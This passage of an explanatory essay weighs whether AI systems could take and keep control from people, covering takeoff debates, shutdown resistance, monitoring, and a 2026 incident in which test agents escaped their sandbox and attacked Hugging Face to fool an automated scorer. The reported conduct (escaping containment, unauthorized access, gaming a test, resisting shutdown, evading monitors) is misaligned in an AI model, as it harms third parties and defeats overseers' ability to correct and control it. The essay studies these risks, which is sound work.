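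- Gorillas could not see what was happening, discuss it or make laws about it. They also had no clever machines of their own.
- Humans never needed gorillas for anything. Machines need power stations, chip factories and repair crews, and people run all of these.

The second difference is less reassuring than it looks, because AI systems learn from the knowledge people took so long to accumulate. The fourth matters most to whether a loss of control would be permanent, but that difference may not last.

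A sceptic could add that intelligence does not always bring control, since people are far cleverer than rats and mosquitoes but have failed to get rid of either. This is a fair reason to doubt that a more intelligent AI would drive humans extinct, but it does not show that humans would keep their power, because rats have survived without any say in where civilisation goes.

### How large a lead could be

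The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. On this index, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. That sounds like a small lead. But if AI progress were ten times faster and the lag stayed at four months, the leader would be ahead by

4 months × 10 = 40 months of progress at today's pace.

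For comparison, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, 37 months later. The growth model from the previous section also shows that the same lead in time produces a larger gap in quality when progress is faster. A four-month lead makes the leader's software about 1.9 times as good as its rival's if software quality doubles every 4.5 months, and about 470 times as good if it doubles ten times as fast.

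Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models depend heavily on how the lag is measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. If AI progress became ten times as fast, a ten-month lag would equal more than eight years of progress at the present rate.

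The leader also has closer competitors than open models. In Epoch AI's figures, which run to May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about three points of each other, less than the uncertainty in the scores. The average gap to open models was eight points. If eight points correspond to four months, three points correspond to about six weeks. If progress were ten times faster, a six-week lead would amount to about 15 months of progress at the present pace. These figures exclude models that companies have not released.

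The calculation also assumes that the followers speed up as much as the leader. If only the leader had automated researchers, the lag would grow, as Amadori and colleagues' first group expects. It would shrink if followers could copy the leader's methods or steal its models.

Even a huge lead might not last. If the leader's progress levels off, as most people expect it eventually would, a follower four months behind on the same curve would reach the same plateau four months later. The leader would have to turn its lead into power within those four months, by building something or by stopping the follower. Whether it could do that depends on how fast software can change the rest of the world.

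### A takeoff that many people share

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project would get far enough ahead to hold power that others could not contest. He debated this in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, in an exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson argued that progress comes from many small innovations that different people make and that then spread. Firms specialise and trade because no firm can do everything well, so he expected a project that kept to itself to soon fall behind a world that shared. Farming and industry each greatly increased the rate of economic growth, and both times large populations shared in that growth. Britain industrialised first and gained an empire, but it did not outgrow the rest of the world combined.

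Yudkowsky replied that the step from chimpanzee to human brains was biologically small but had enormous effects. A machine that could redesign its own mind might take a similar step without needing to trade with anyone.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related case in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an overwhelmingly powerful system, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that plenty of people will want to use. The world would therefore change a great deal before the most powerful system arrived. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. The most powerful system would then face armies, companies and security teams that already had AI nearly as good, rather than unaided humans.

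So far, AI development looks more like what Hanson and Christiano described than like a lone project. Several companies are close together, and downloadable models are months behind. But Christiano's argument relies on "slightly worse" systems being in wide use when the best one appears. At ten times the present pace, a system four months old would be much worse than the newest one, and few armies or companies replace their equipment in four months. Even smooth progress could therefore be too fast for rivals to keep up.

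### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the discussion puts too much weight on intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish it from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people can alter the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and technology than early hunter-gatherers, whose brains were much the same. They see AI as more technology of this kind, which people can use to increase their own power. An AI system's power depends largely on what people connect it to and allow it to do, so Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on keeping AI systems from gaining power.

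Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can become superhuman at the tasks a takeover would need. They think few real tasks leave as much room for improvement as chess, which machines play far better than any person. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. Some of what decides an election is close to random, and extra intelligence does not help to predict it.

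Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, then both at Harvard, apply a similar idea to long-range planning in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022). Small events have large and unpredictable effects over time, so extra skill at processing information helps less the further ahead one plans. It can greatly improve a piece of code but is little help in predicting which policy will bring power in ten years. People who run companies and countries do not seem to need the analytic ability of top scientists. Barak and Edelman also argue that AI can be very useful for short, well-defined jobs without having long-term aims. An AI with its own long-term plans would then be competing against human leaders who had excellent short-term AI tools, and its advantage over them would be smallest in long-range strategy.

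This is a good reason to doubt stories in which a machine foresees every countermove, but it is a less convincing reason to expect that people could contest a machine's power in general. A trader can get rich by predicting prices slightly better than other traders, even if everyone predicts them badly. Similarly, a system could gain power through many short-term successes, changing its plans as it went, and do so faster than any human organisation. Human leaders would also need tools that reliably served their interests. If their short-term tools had the same faults as the long-term planner, those tools could work against them too.

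### The time experiments take

Even a perfect plan may require technology that nobody has yet, and developing new technology usually takes experiments. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that intelligence can improve the choice of experiments but cannot make each one run faster.

He models a researcher who picks one hypothesis at a time from a pool in which a fraction r are productive. Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β the researcher finds the best hypothesis, and otherwise picks at random. The chance of a productive choice is therefore

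π(β) = β + (1 − β) × r

Each test takes the same time whoever runs it, so the ratio of two researchers' π values is the ratio of their rates of progress. Suppose a superintelligent researcher has β = 0.9 and an ordinary one has β = 0.1. If half the hypotheses are productive, the first is only 1.7 times as fast, because the second often succeeds by luck. If one in ten is productive, the first is 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the ratio rises toward a limit of 0.9/0.1 = 9.

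In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher with perfect judgement needed 902 units of time when tests took as long as physical experiments, and 9.4 when they ran at digital speed. Compulsory waits for authorisation also slowed the cleverest systems the most, proportionally. In the digital setting, they cut the superintelligent system's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The superintelligent system wasted little time on bad ideas, so waiting for approval took up a larger share of its total time.

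The ceiling of nine comes from the values Luuk chose for β, and nobody knows what values would describe people and a superintelligence. The model also leaves out some uses of intelligence. A better scientist designs experiments that settle several questions at once or works out the answer from existing data, and a well-equipped one runs a thousand experiments in parallel. Luuk accepts that the simulation is not a model of real AI systems and that it leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone.

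His basic point holds despite these objections, because cells still take time to grow and factories take time to build. He concludes that competence would increase in "an explosion in slow motion", over months or years. That pace would help people contest a takeover while it was under way, but much less afterwards, since machines already in charge could wait for their experiments to finish. Luuk makes an exception for digital systems, where tests can be almost instant and a successful attack can bring control immediately.

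### A test in one domain

The best recent evidence on that exception comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, on the hardest simulated company network it had built. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. AISI had not planted a weakness for them to find. An older OpenAI model never succeeded. AISI had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network only that April.

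GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

Zorz also lists the test's substantial limits. The network had automated protection but no active defenders, human or AI, who might have noticed and removed an intruder. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not describe the versions the public uses. A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had no real users, and the models had a single narrow goal.

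The test still weakens one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. If power depends on access, people can limit a system's power by deciding what to connect it to. But a system that can break into networks can get access that nobody gave it. In the test, intelligence gave the system control of a network quickly and cheaply. The test cannot show whether this would also happen against defenders with their own AI, which is the situation Hanson and Christiano expect. Controlling a country is also much harder than controlling an office network, in large part because it depends on physical things that people operate.

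### Machines that could run without people

Machines that gained the upper hand over people would still need electricity, spare parts and new chips. Cotra proposes the milestone of a self-sufficient AI population, one that could keep running and copying itself indefinitely if every human died suddenly. Its robots would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips and build data centres. The population would also have to cope with shortages and accidents that nobody had planned for. AI Impacts argues that until machines reach this point, one that killed everyone would probably doom itself too, because people run the power plants.

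Machines' ability to maintain themselves matters most for whether a loss of human control would be permanent. Their other advantages might let them win a conflict, but if they still needed people, they would have to keep them alive and working, and those people might stop. Without maintenance, even machines that nobody could defeat would run down. Once machines could maintain themselves, refusing to work would no longer give people any power over them.

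Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, in their published conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about the physical world. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, so better AI would quickly make them useful. Lee thinks the hardware is also a long way off. Human hands are extraordinarily sensitive, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is useless. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialised machines and keep a person for the rest, because that will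 be cheaper.

Lee also points to tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest by trial and error. She also takes seriously the possibility that superintelligent systems could bypass robots by designing tiny self-replicating machines, though Lee thinks that might also take decades.

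People may lose their leverage before AI becomes fully self-sufficient, though. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. If that number fell to a few thousand, a takeover would need only a small group of willing or coerced helpers. Lee doubts that AI systems could rely on so few people while still needing any, because the remaining jobs are scattered and workers would have to be on site, for example at a mine in Chile.

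Being needed doesn't put people in charge, either. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers and ruled them for generations. Refusing to work succeeds only when enough people do it together and can survive the response, which could be severe if machines controlled food or electricity. Cotra accepts that AI systems might take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry them out, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes nobody would put up with it.

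Still, the enslaved people of Haiti did overthrow their owners. As long as machines need human labour, people have at least one realistic means of regaining control, even if using it would be terrible and might take generations. But people partly decide when they lose it. Cotra expects chip makers and AI companies to automate their operations as soon as they can, for ordinary commercial reasons, so people may give up this leverage before any machine tries to take it.

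### Many machines instead of one

In the discussion so far, the winner has been one system, or a group that acts as one. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) say this picture is almost certainly wrong. They argue that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine can have more of than a person, and that human intelligence already belongs to groups. In their account, each earlier explosion of intelligence came from a new way of living or working together: larger primate groups, then language, then writing, law and bureaucracy.

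They find the same pattern inside AI models. In an earlier study, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that models trained to reason produce something like a debate between different points of view, and that strengthening this debate made the models more accurate on hard problems. The three expect the next intelligence explosion to look like a growing city, with billions of people and even more AI agents working in changing combinations. They propose keeping it in order by setting power against power, as the American constitution does. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software.

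If Evans and colleagues are right, a singleton is unlikely to arise from one machine improving itself alone. But many competing AIs need not leave humans in charge. Humans are numerous, divided and often at war, and their divisions have not given gorillas any power over them. Evans and colleagues describe a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy, and they say the system was functionally more intelligent than he was. People in a city of AI agents might be in the same position. The paper says that humans remain in the loop, but this is mostly a proposal for how to design institutions, and institutions designed this way would have to compete with others that left people out because people are slow.

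Rivalry between machines would help people who had something to offer. When Hernán Cortés attacked the Aztec capital, the Tlaxcalans joined him with thousands of soldiers. They won privileges under Spanish rule that other peoples did not get, but they did not rule Mexico. People the machines no longer needed would have less to bargain with than the Tlaxcalans did.

A more hopeful reply is that some of the AIs might be on our side. Christiano (2019) examined a version of this idea that he called the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that if a hostile AI has a good strategy for gaining influence, people with equally capable AI can copy it, so each side should end up with influence roughly in proportion to the resources it started with. He described several ways this could fail. For example, people need food and clean air, which a hostile AI could threaten without endangering itself. The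 assumption also requires AI systems that are as capable as their rivals and reliably loyal. If the companies' leading systems all had similar faults, having several would not give people a loyal one.

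## Whether faults could be corrected and escaped systems stopped

People usually make a technology safe by using it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. The third condition of the argument is that this approach would fail for the AI systems that mattered most. People could try to correct a faulty system while it still ran on its developer's computers or, if it escaped, try to stop it.

### Why a system might resist correction

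Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it keeps running. Stuart Russell's example is a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. It also has a reason to resist being retrained to make tea, because it would then fetch less coffee. A system with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to stop people from correcting that goal.

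The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, expects this problem to be severe. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, and that these goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.

The main objection is that trained systems need not have goals of this kind. The coffee robot's only goal is an outcome, but developers can train a model to work within limits and to treat an instruction to stop as the end of the job, so that it loses nothing by stopping. Even a system with a reason to resist may have only a weak one, since resistance is risky and may fail. But companies want agents that keep working on long, difficult tasks, and training a system to overcome obstacles may teach it to treat people as obstacles too.

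Experiments have not settled whether AI systems would resist shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues (2025) gave models a series of questions and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions, and some leading models did. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, but treats most of the results for another twelve models as possible evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes resistance in some situations from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist even when doing so would lead to an existential catastrophe.

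### Faults that pass to successors

During an intelligence explosion, a faulty system might also design its own replacement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has warned that small errors would accumulate over many generations unless the method of aligning each new system were perfect. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports his figures, in which a method that is 99.9% accurate drops to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500.

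A toy calculation with a less accurate method shows how much depends on checking. Suppose each system passes on 99% of the intended aims to its successor and nothing restores the rest. After 50 generations, the share that survives is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61, or about 60%.

If testers find and repair 90% of the loss in each new system, the loss per generation falls to 0.1% and about 95% survives. They can do better by comparing each system with the original aims instead of with its predecessor, because they can then repair losses that earlier tests missed. If they repaired only half of the accumulated loss each time, the surviving share would settle at about 99%, however many generations followed.

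These numbers are invented, and real aims would not be lost at a steady rate. One serious fault could matter more than a hundred small ones. A fault could also damage the checks, especially if each generation of AI tests the next. But imperfect copying need not end badly if people keep a sound record of what they intended and have time to act on it. They would have less time if development sped up, since 50 generations take 12.5 years at four a year but 15 months at 40 a year.

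A machine with aims of its own would also have difficulty passing them on. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* notes that an early misaligned system would have to solve the alignment problem in secret to build a successor that kept its goals. It might decide that this was too risky and try to escape instead. Faults inherited through a long series of machines are therefore a danger to the machines' control of the future as well as to people's.

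### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that trial and error stops working once AI systems are strong enough to defeat humanity. People survive their mistakes with weaker systems and can learn from them, but a mistake with a stronger one could kill everyone. Safety methods must therefore work the first time people rely on them against a system that could defeat humanity, although people can only have tested them on weaker systems. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach once it has left.

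Weaker AI systems could reveal faults before people build stronger ones. This would help only if the stronger systems had the same faults, and if people noticed the faults and had time to act. That time could be short. MIRI points out that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

The argument is most convincing for a fault that stays hidden until the system can win, as in Bostrom's takeover story, because tests would not reveal the fault. But the system would have to judge its own chances correctly. Many systems of different abilities might have to decide when to act, and some could try too early. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adds that a system that expected people to replace it soon might take a large risk instead of waiting. The first system to try might well not be the first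 that could win, and people would learn a great deal from a failed attempt.

### What the Hugging Face incident taught

People learned a lesson of this kind from weaker systems in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that 700 of those agents had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

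The agents were trying to pass a test, and some of its problems may have had no solution. They had already found a way to produce answers without doing the work, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The goal of passing the test was enough to lead them to seek unauthorized access, without any long-term plan. Some agents refused to take part.

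The incident shows most clearly how the response to a fault can be delayed. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, the security team revoked their access, rebuilt the service and let testing resume. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. The people who led the repair did not know what their colleagues had seen in May, so they fixed the damage without understanding its cause.

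According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, after they had been active in its systems for about two and a half days. OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised its agents were responsible on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

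Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quickly stopped the tests, locked away the main model and paused part of its training programme. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had monitors that read models' written reasoning but had not been running them on these tests. Its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, although they depend on that reasoning staying readable. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

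The incident supports both sides of the argument about first tries. OpenAI found specific faults and changed its training and safeguards in response. But it had also misread more than six weeks of warnings before the breach. This was also an easy case for recovery, because although the agents ran code on other companies' servers, the models themselves were on OpenAI's computers, where people could turn them off.

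Better monitoring would shorten such delays, but monitoring still misses a lot. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested the monitoring described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The monitors missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

### A model of the oversight race

*Dynamical models of AI governability*, published in 2026 by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, tries to calculate whether oversight would survive once AI does most of the work of building AI. It divides that work into two pools. Cooperative work makes the next systems easier to oversee and correct, while uncooperative work makes them harder to oversee and tends to make them uncooperative too. People and cooperative AI sometimes produce uncooperative systems by accident, which the paper calls leakage. They also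 build monitoring, which uncooperative AI works against.

With EleutherAI's central assumption that both pools reproduce equally well, the main step is

new uncooperative work = (1 − f) × (k × C + U)

Here C is the cooperative work, by people and AI together, and U is the uncooperative work. The leakage rate k is 0.062, and f, the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed, is 0.28. EleutherAI estimates that 5% of AI work is uncooperative now and that people still do about five times as much of the work as AI. For each unit of AI work, C is therefore 0.95 + 5 = 5.95, and the formula gives

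0.72 × (0.062 × 5.95 + 0.05) ≈ 0.30

That is about 5% of everything produced, so the uncooperative share stays where it is. When AI does nearly all the work, C falls to 0.95 and the formula gives

0.72 × (0.062 × 0.95 + 0.05) ≈ 0.078

The total is now slightly less than one unit, so about 8% of new work is uncooperative. The share has started to rise, though nobody has become more careless, because people used to dilute the uncooperative systems, which now make up a larger part of the workforce that builds their successors. If f never changed, the share would settle at about 16%. But uncooperative work also weakens monitoring, so in the full model the share settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk.

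Fairly modest changes, such as halving leakage or tripling investment in monitoring, would keep the share below 10%. Fixing known problems faster helps less. Developers would have to work about six times as fast to get the share below 10%, and even extreme speed could not get it much below 8%, because they can only fix problems they have found. But if uncooperative work became just 3 or 4% better at reproducing itself, it would take over completely, according to *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, a companion essay by the model's author.

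Watching for warning signs helps, but it cannot prove that things are going well. In EleutherAI's simulations, 35% of futures ended well. The share was 60% among futures where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI first did as much of the work as people, and 29% among those where it was higher. Yet for every future that ended well, there was at least one that ended badly even though its level of observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good one's throughout.

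The author puts little weight on the predictions. Almost no misbehaviour reproduces itself today, and nobody knows how much will in future. If a tenth of misbehaviour did, the uncooperative share would end up around 1.5%. The model also leaves out changes in policy and open conflict between the two pools, so it is least reliable where the uncooperative share is large, and it cannot show that a loss of control would be permanent.

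The model is more useful as a picture of how people could lose the ability to correct faults. In it, people don't hand over control at any single moment. In the futures where the share passes 20%, it typically does so about 1.4 years after AI work catches up with human work, and in the fastest quarter it takes five months or less. People would have many chances to intervene, but the early ones would matter most. The companion essay argues that systems able to sabotage one in 50 pieces of safety research would struggle to prevent a discovery. But if they did most of that research, people would have lost the tools they needed to find the fault.

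### Three ways to stop a system that has spread

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the RAND Corporation, examined three responses to a hostile system that could not be corrected and has copied itself around the world. The United States might be able to carry out these responses alone and at short notice.

The most destructive way to stop an escaped system is to disable electronics by exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth, which produces an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. Many computers might survive inside buildings, and nobody can know the effect without trying it. The pulse could wreck the power grids that people need, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. This option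 would make sense only if it did more harm to the machines than to the people fighting them.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but there is no central switch. The government would need control of nearly all the large network companies at once, and many are outside the United States. Disabling the system that turns website names into numerical addresses might be easier. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine are based in the United States. But the names exist mainly for people's convenience, so a capable machine might not need them. Physically disconnecting the main exchange points and undersea cables would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and some traffic would still get through. Hospitals, banks and emergency services would lose connections they depend on. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the escaped system, and people would have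 to organise its removal without the internet.

Using another AI against the hostile system might do less damage. One version would spread through computers and use up the resources the hostile system needed, and another would find the system and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the alternatives, though they are speculative. But a counter-AI may need as much independence as its opponent to win, and people could then lose control of it too. If they built in an off switch, the opponent might find it. The counter-AI would still have one large advantage, because people could give it whole data centres while its opponent had to steal computing power.

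Vermeer concludes that the existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries. He deliberately chose a severe scenario, in which a hostile system is already spreading worldwide and can survive without human maintenance, something no system can do today. He also excluded local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and anything that would need long negotiations during the crisis. The study is good evidence that nobody has a dependable way to stop an escaped system in the worst case, but much weaker evidence about a smaller escape that people notice early.

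### Containment and recovery

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, from May 2026, starts from the data centres, networks, power, factories and robots that an AI system needs to operate on a global scale. People contain the system by cutting off some of these resources. They then have to remove the system before restoring the resources, because otherwise it would regain access to them.

The right response depends on whether the system is working against people. If many AI systems set off a runaway process that none of them intended, automatic circuit breakers can halt it, much as stock exchanges suspend trading in a crash. A hostile system would adapt, so the paper proposes increasingly severe measures, which people keep in place until they have confirmed that the danger is over. The first measures are closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next are shutting down networks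 and data centres. The last is shutting down power and production, which could disrupt food, water and medicine for billions of people.

Removing an escaped system may be the hardest part of stopping it, because dormant copies could survive containment and restart when people reconnect their machines. The Hugging Face incident included a mild version of this problem. On 19 July, a different OpenAI model in a separate test gained administrator access using something earlier agents had left behind. The safest remedy is to keep the networks off or replace the equipment, but according to the paper, people are unlikely to do either unless the damage is already close to existential.

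To stop an escaped system, people also have to know what is attacking them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing senior US security officials found they had to establish who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. OpenAI took a week to discover that it was behind a real one. The May 2026 paper omits detection and includes little on how countries would coordinate, so its ladder assumes that people have already solved two of the most difficult problems.

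Its best ideas concern what people could do beforehand. Robots could have hardware that stops them from working unless human-controlled equipment regularly renews their permission. Power stations could have physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack could override. The Center for a New American Security has proposed a similar permission system for AI chips, which would run only with a valid licence. Food reserves and backup supplies would make a shutdown less deadly, so leaders would be more willing to order one. None of this requires people to outwit a superintelligence, but they would have to do most of it before the emergency, and in many countries at once.

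### What an escaped system would have to lack

People could still recover after a system escaped, depending on what else it could do. Hiding alone would not make its control permanent. A system that openly ran the world would be easy to detect, and people might still be able to cut off what it needed. Secrecy matters more at the beginning, when it gives a system time to spread and to weaken the monitoring and defences people would use against it.

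AI systems are already starting to gain the ability to spread between computers. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype computer virus that runs its AI model on the machines it infects. Systems like this could be much harder to remove, but a copy on a stolen computer still needs electricity and, eventually, a replacement computer.

Whether people could regain control therefore depends mostly on two other abilities the system might have. One is running a self-sufficient machine industry. Without it, a shutdown threatens every copy of the system, including those that people cannot find. The other is killing or disabling people before they can organise a shutdown, for example with an engineered disease. If a system had neither ability, both sides would rely on the same supplies during a shutdown, and the side that could do without them for longer would win. People lived without electricity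 for most of their history, but modern cities would struggle to do so for long without stores of food, water and medicine.

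## Whether a machine-run order could last indefinitely

The fourth condition of the argument is that if machines took control from people, their rule would not end. Rulers have often wanted their arrangements to last forever, but none has succeeded. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire was about a century old when the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Given this history, it would be natural to hope that machine rule would end too, so anyone who accepts the condition has to explain why machines would succeed where these rulers failed.

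*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest explanation of how a machine-run order could last. They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, but they do not rely on superintelligence. They argue that with such AI, an institution could preserve a detailed set of goals without loss and pursue them for millions or perhaps trillions of years. They say little about how likely anyone is to try this.

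### Why past regimes changed

The most familiar reason political orders change is that people die. A new ruler may want different things from the old one, and in a democracy each generation of voters replaces the last. Bryan Caplan, an economist whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AI systems do not age, and a system with copies in many places would survive any accident or assassination. But death may matter less than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, because something else usually removes dictators first.

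Rulers are often brought down by their own side. Hanson (2021) argues in *Will tech help totalitarians?* that governments fall when enough of the local military power coordinates against them. This is why, on his account, totalitarian rulers control schools and newspapers and fill the population with spies to stop people from finding out how many others would join a revolt. A regime whose soldiers, police and officials were loyal machines would have no human supporters who could desert it. People outside the regime could still rebel, but they would have to win without help from inside.

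Foreigners can bring down a regime by invading, or just by setting an example. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in other societies were obviously richer and happier. Japan had almost given up guns, but that ended when an American fleet arrived in 1853. A regime that governed the whole world would face neither threat, because there would be no foreigners.

New technology changes values more slowly. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop if people or machines ever ran out of important things to invent. They might stop mattering sooner, because a new technology can tip the balance only between factions that are already fairly evenly matched.

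Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), adds two more causes. Governments have never been able to monitor everything in their territory, and most modern ones do not want to keep things as they are, because voters expect them to make life better. Better technology would weaken the first cause. The second might fade if there were less left to improve, and it would not apply to machines that did not answer to voters.

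This argument is a good reason not to treat history as proof that every order must fall. It is weaker support for the claim that a machine-run order would last, because unknown causes of change could remain after the known ones are removed. Finnveden and colleagues accept that their list of causes is incomplete.

### Preserving a goal without errors

An order that lasted a million years would need some way to preserve its founders' purpose. Writing is a poor tool for this because later readers can't question the writers. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem created by a new technology, for example. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing whole minds instead, either as digital copies of human brains or as AI systems that have spent a long time learning exactly what the founders meant. Later generations could start up a stored mind and ask it about new problems.

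Digital storage makes exact preservation possible because each bit is either 0 or 1. If a stray particle flips a bit, a computer can restore it from other copies. *AGI and Lock-in* links to a calculation of how many copies this would take over a billion years. It starts from an error rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 × 10^−11 per bit per day. The chance that a single unprotected bit would go a billion years without flipping is

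e^(−1.5 × 10^−11 × 365 × 10^9) ≈ 0.4%

Now suppose the computer stores every bit several times, and once a day resets all the copies of a bit to whatever value most of them have. With three copies, an error becomes permanent only if two of them flip on the same day. This is very rare, but a petabyte of data contains 8 × 10^15 bits and would still pick up about two million errors. With five copies, three have to flip on the same day, and the chance of that for any one bit is

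10 × (1.5 × 10^−11)^3 ≈ 3.4 × 10^−32 per day

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three copies out of five. The whole petabyte would have about a 99.99% chance of surviving a billion years without an error.

Five copies in one building would not survive an earthquake, so the calculation assumes five copies at each of five separate sites. If each site has a one in a thousand chance of failing on any given day, and its operators replace it within a day, the chance that at least one site is working at all times over a billion years is about 99.96%. Keeping one petabyte safe for that long would therefore take 25 petabytes of storage. The extra storage would be small for a few crucial minds, but large for everything a civilisation knows. Similar methods protect computation, and the resources they require grow only slightly faster than the number of operations.

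The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that failures are independent. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Will we ever solve the problem of losing data* (2026) gives examples of copies that fail together because one administrator controls them all, one government orders their destruction, they come from the same flawed batch, or the money for storing them runs out. If some common cause has a one in a million chance of destroying every copy in a given year, the data has a 37% chance of lasting a million years and about a 0.005% chance of lasting ten million, however many copies there are.

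Finnveden and colleagues accept this, and claim only that destroying the stored goals would take a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action. The library's remedy is to keep copies with different weaknesses and repair them as they break. Machines could do the same, but the remedy would be harder to apply to minds than to files. Identical copies of an AI system have the same weaknesses, so an argument or attack that corrupted one would probably corrupt them all, and a majority vote would then confirm the error.

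### What else the order would need

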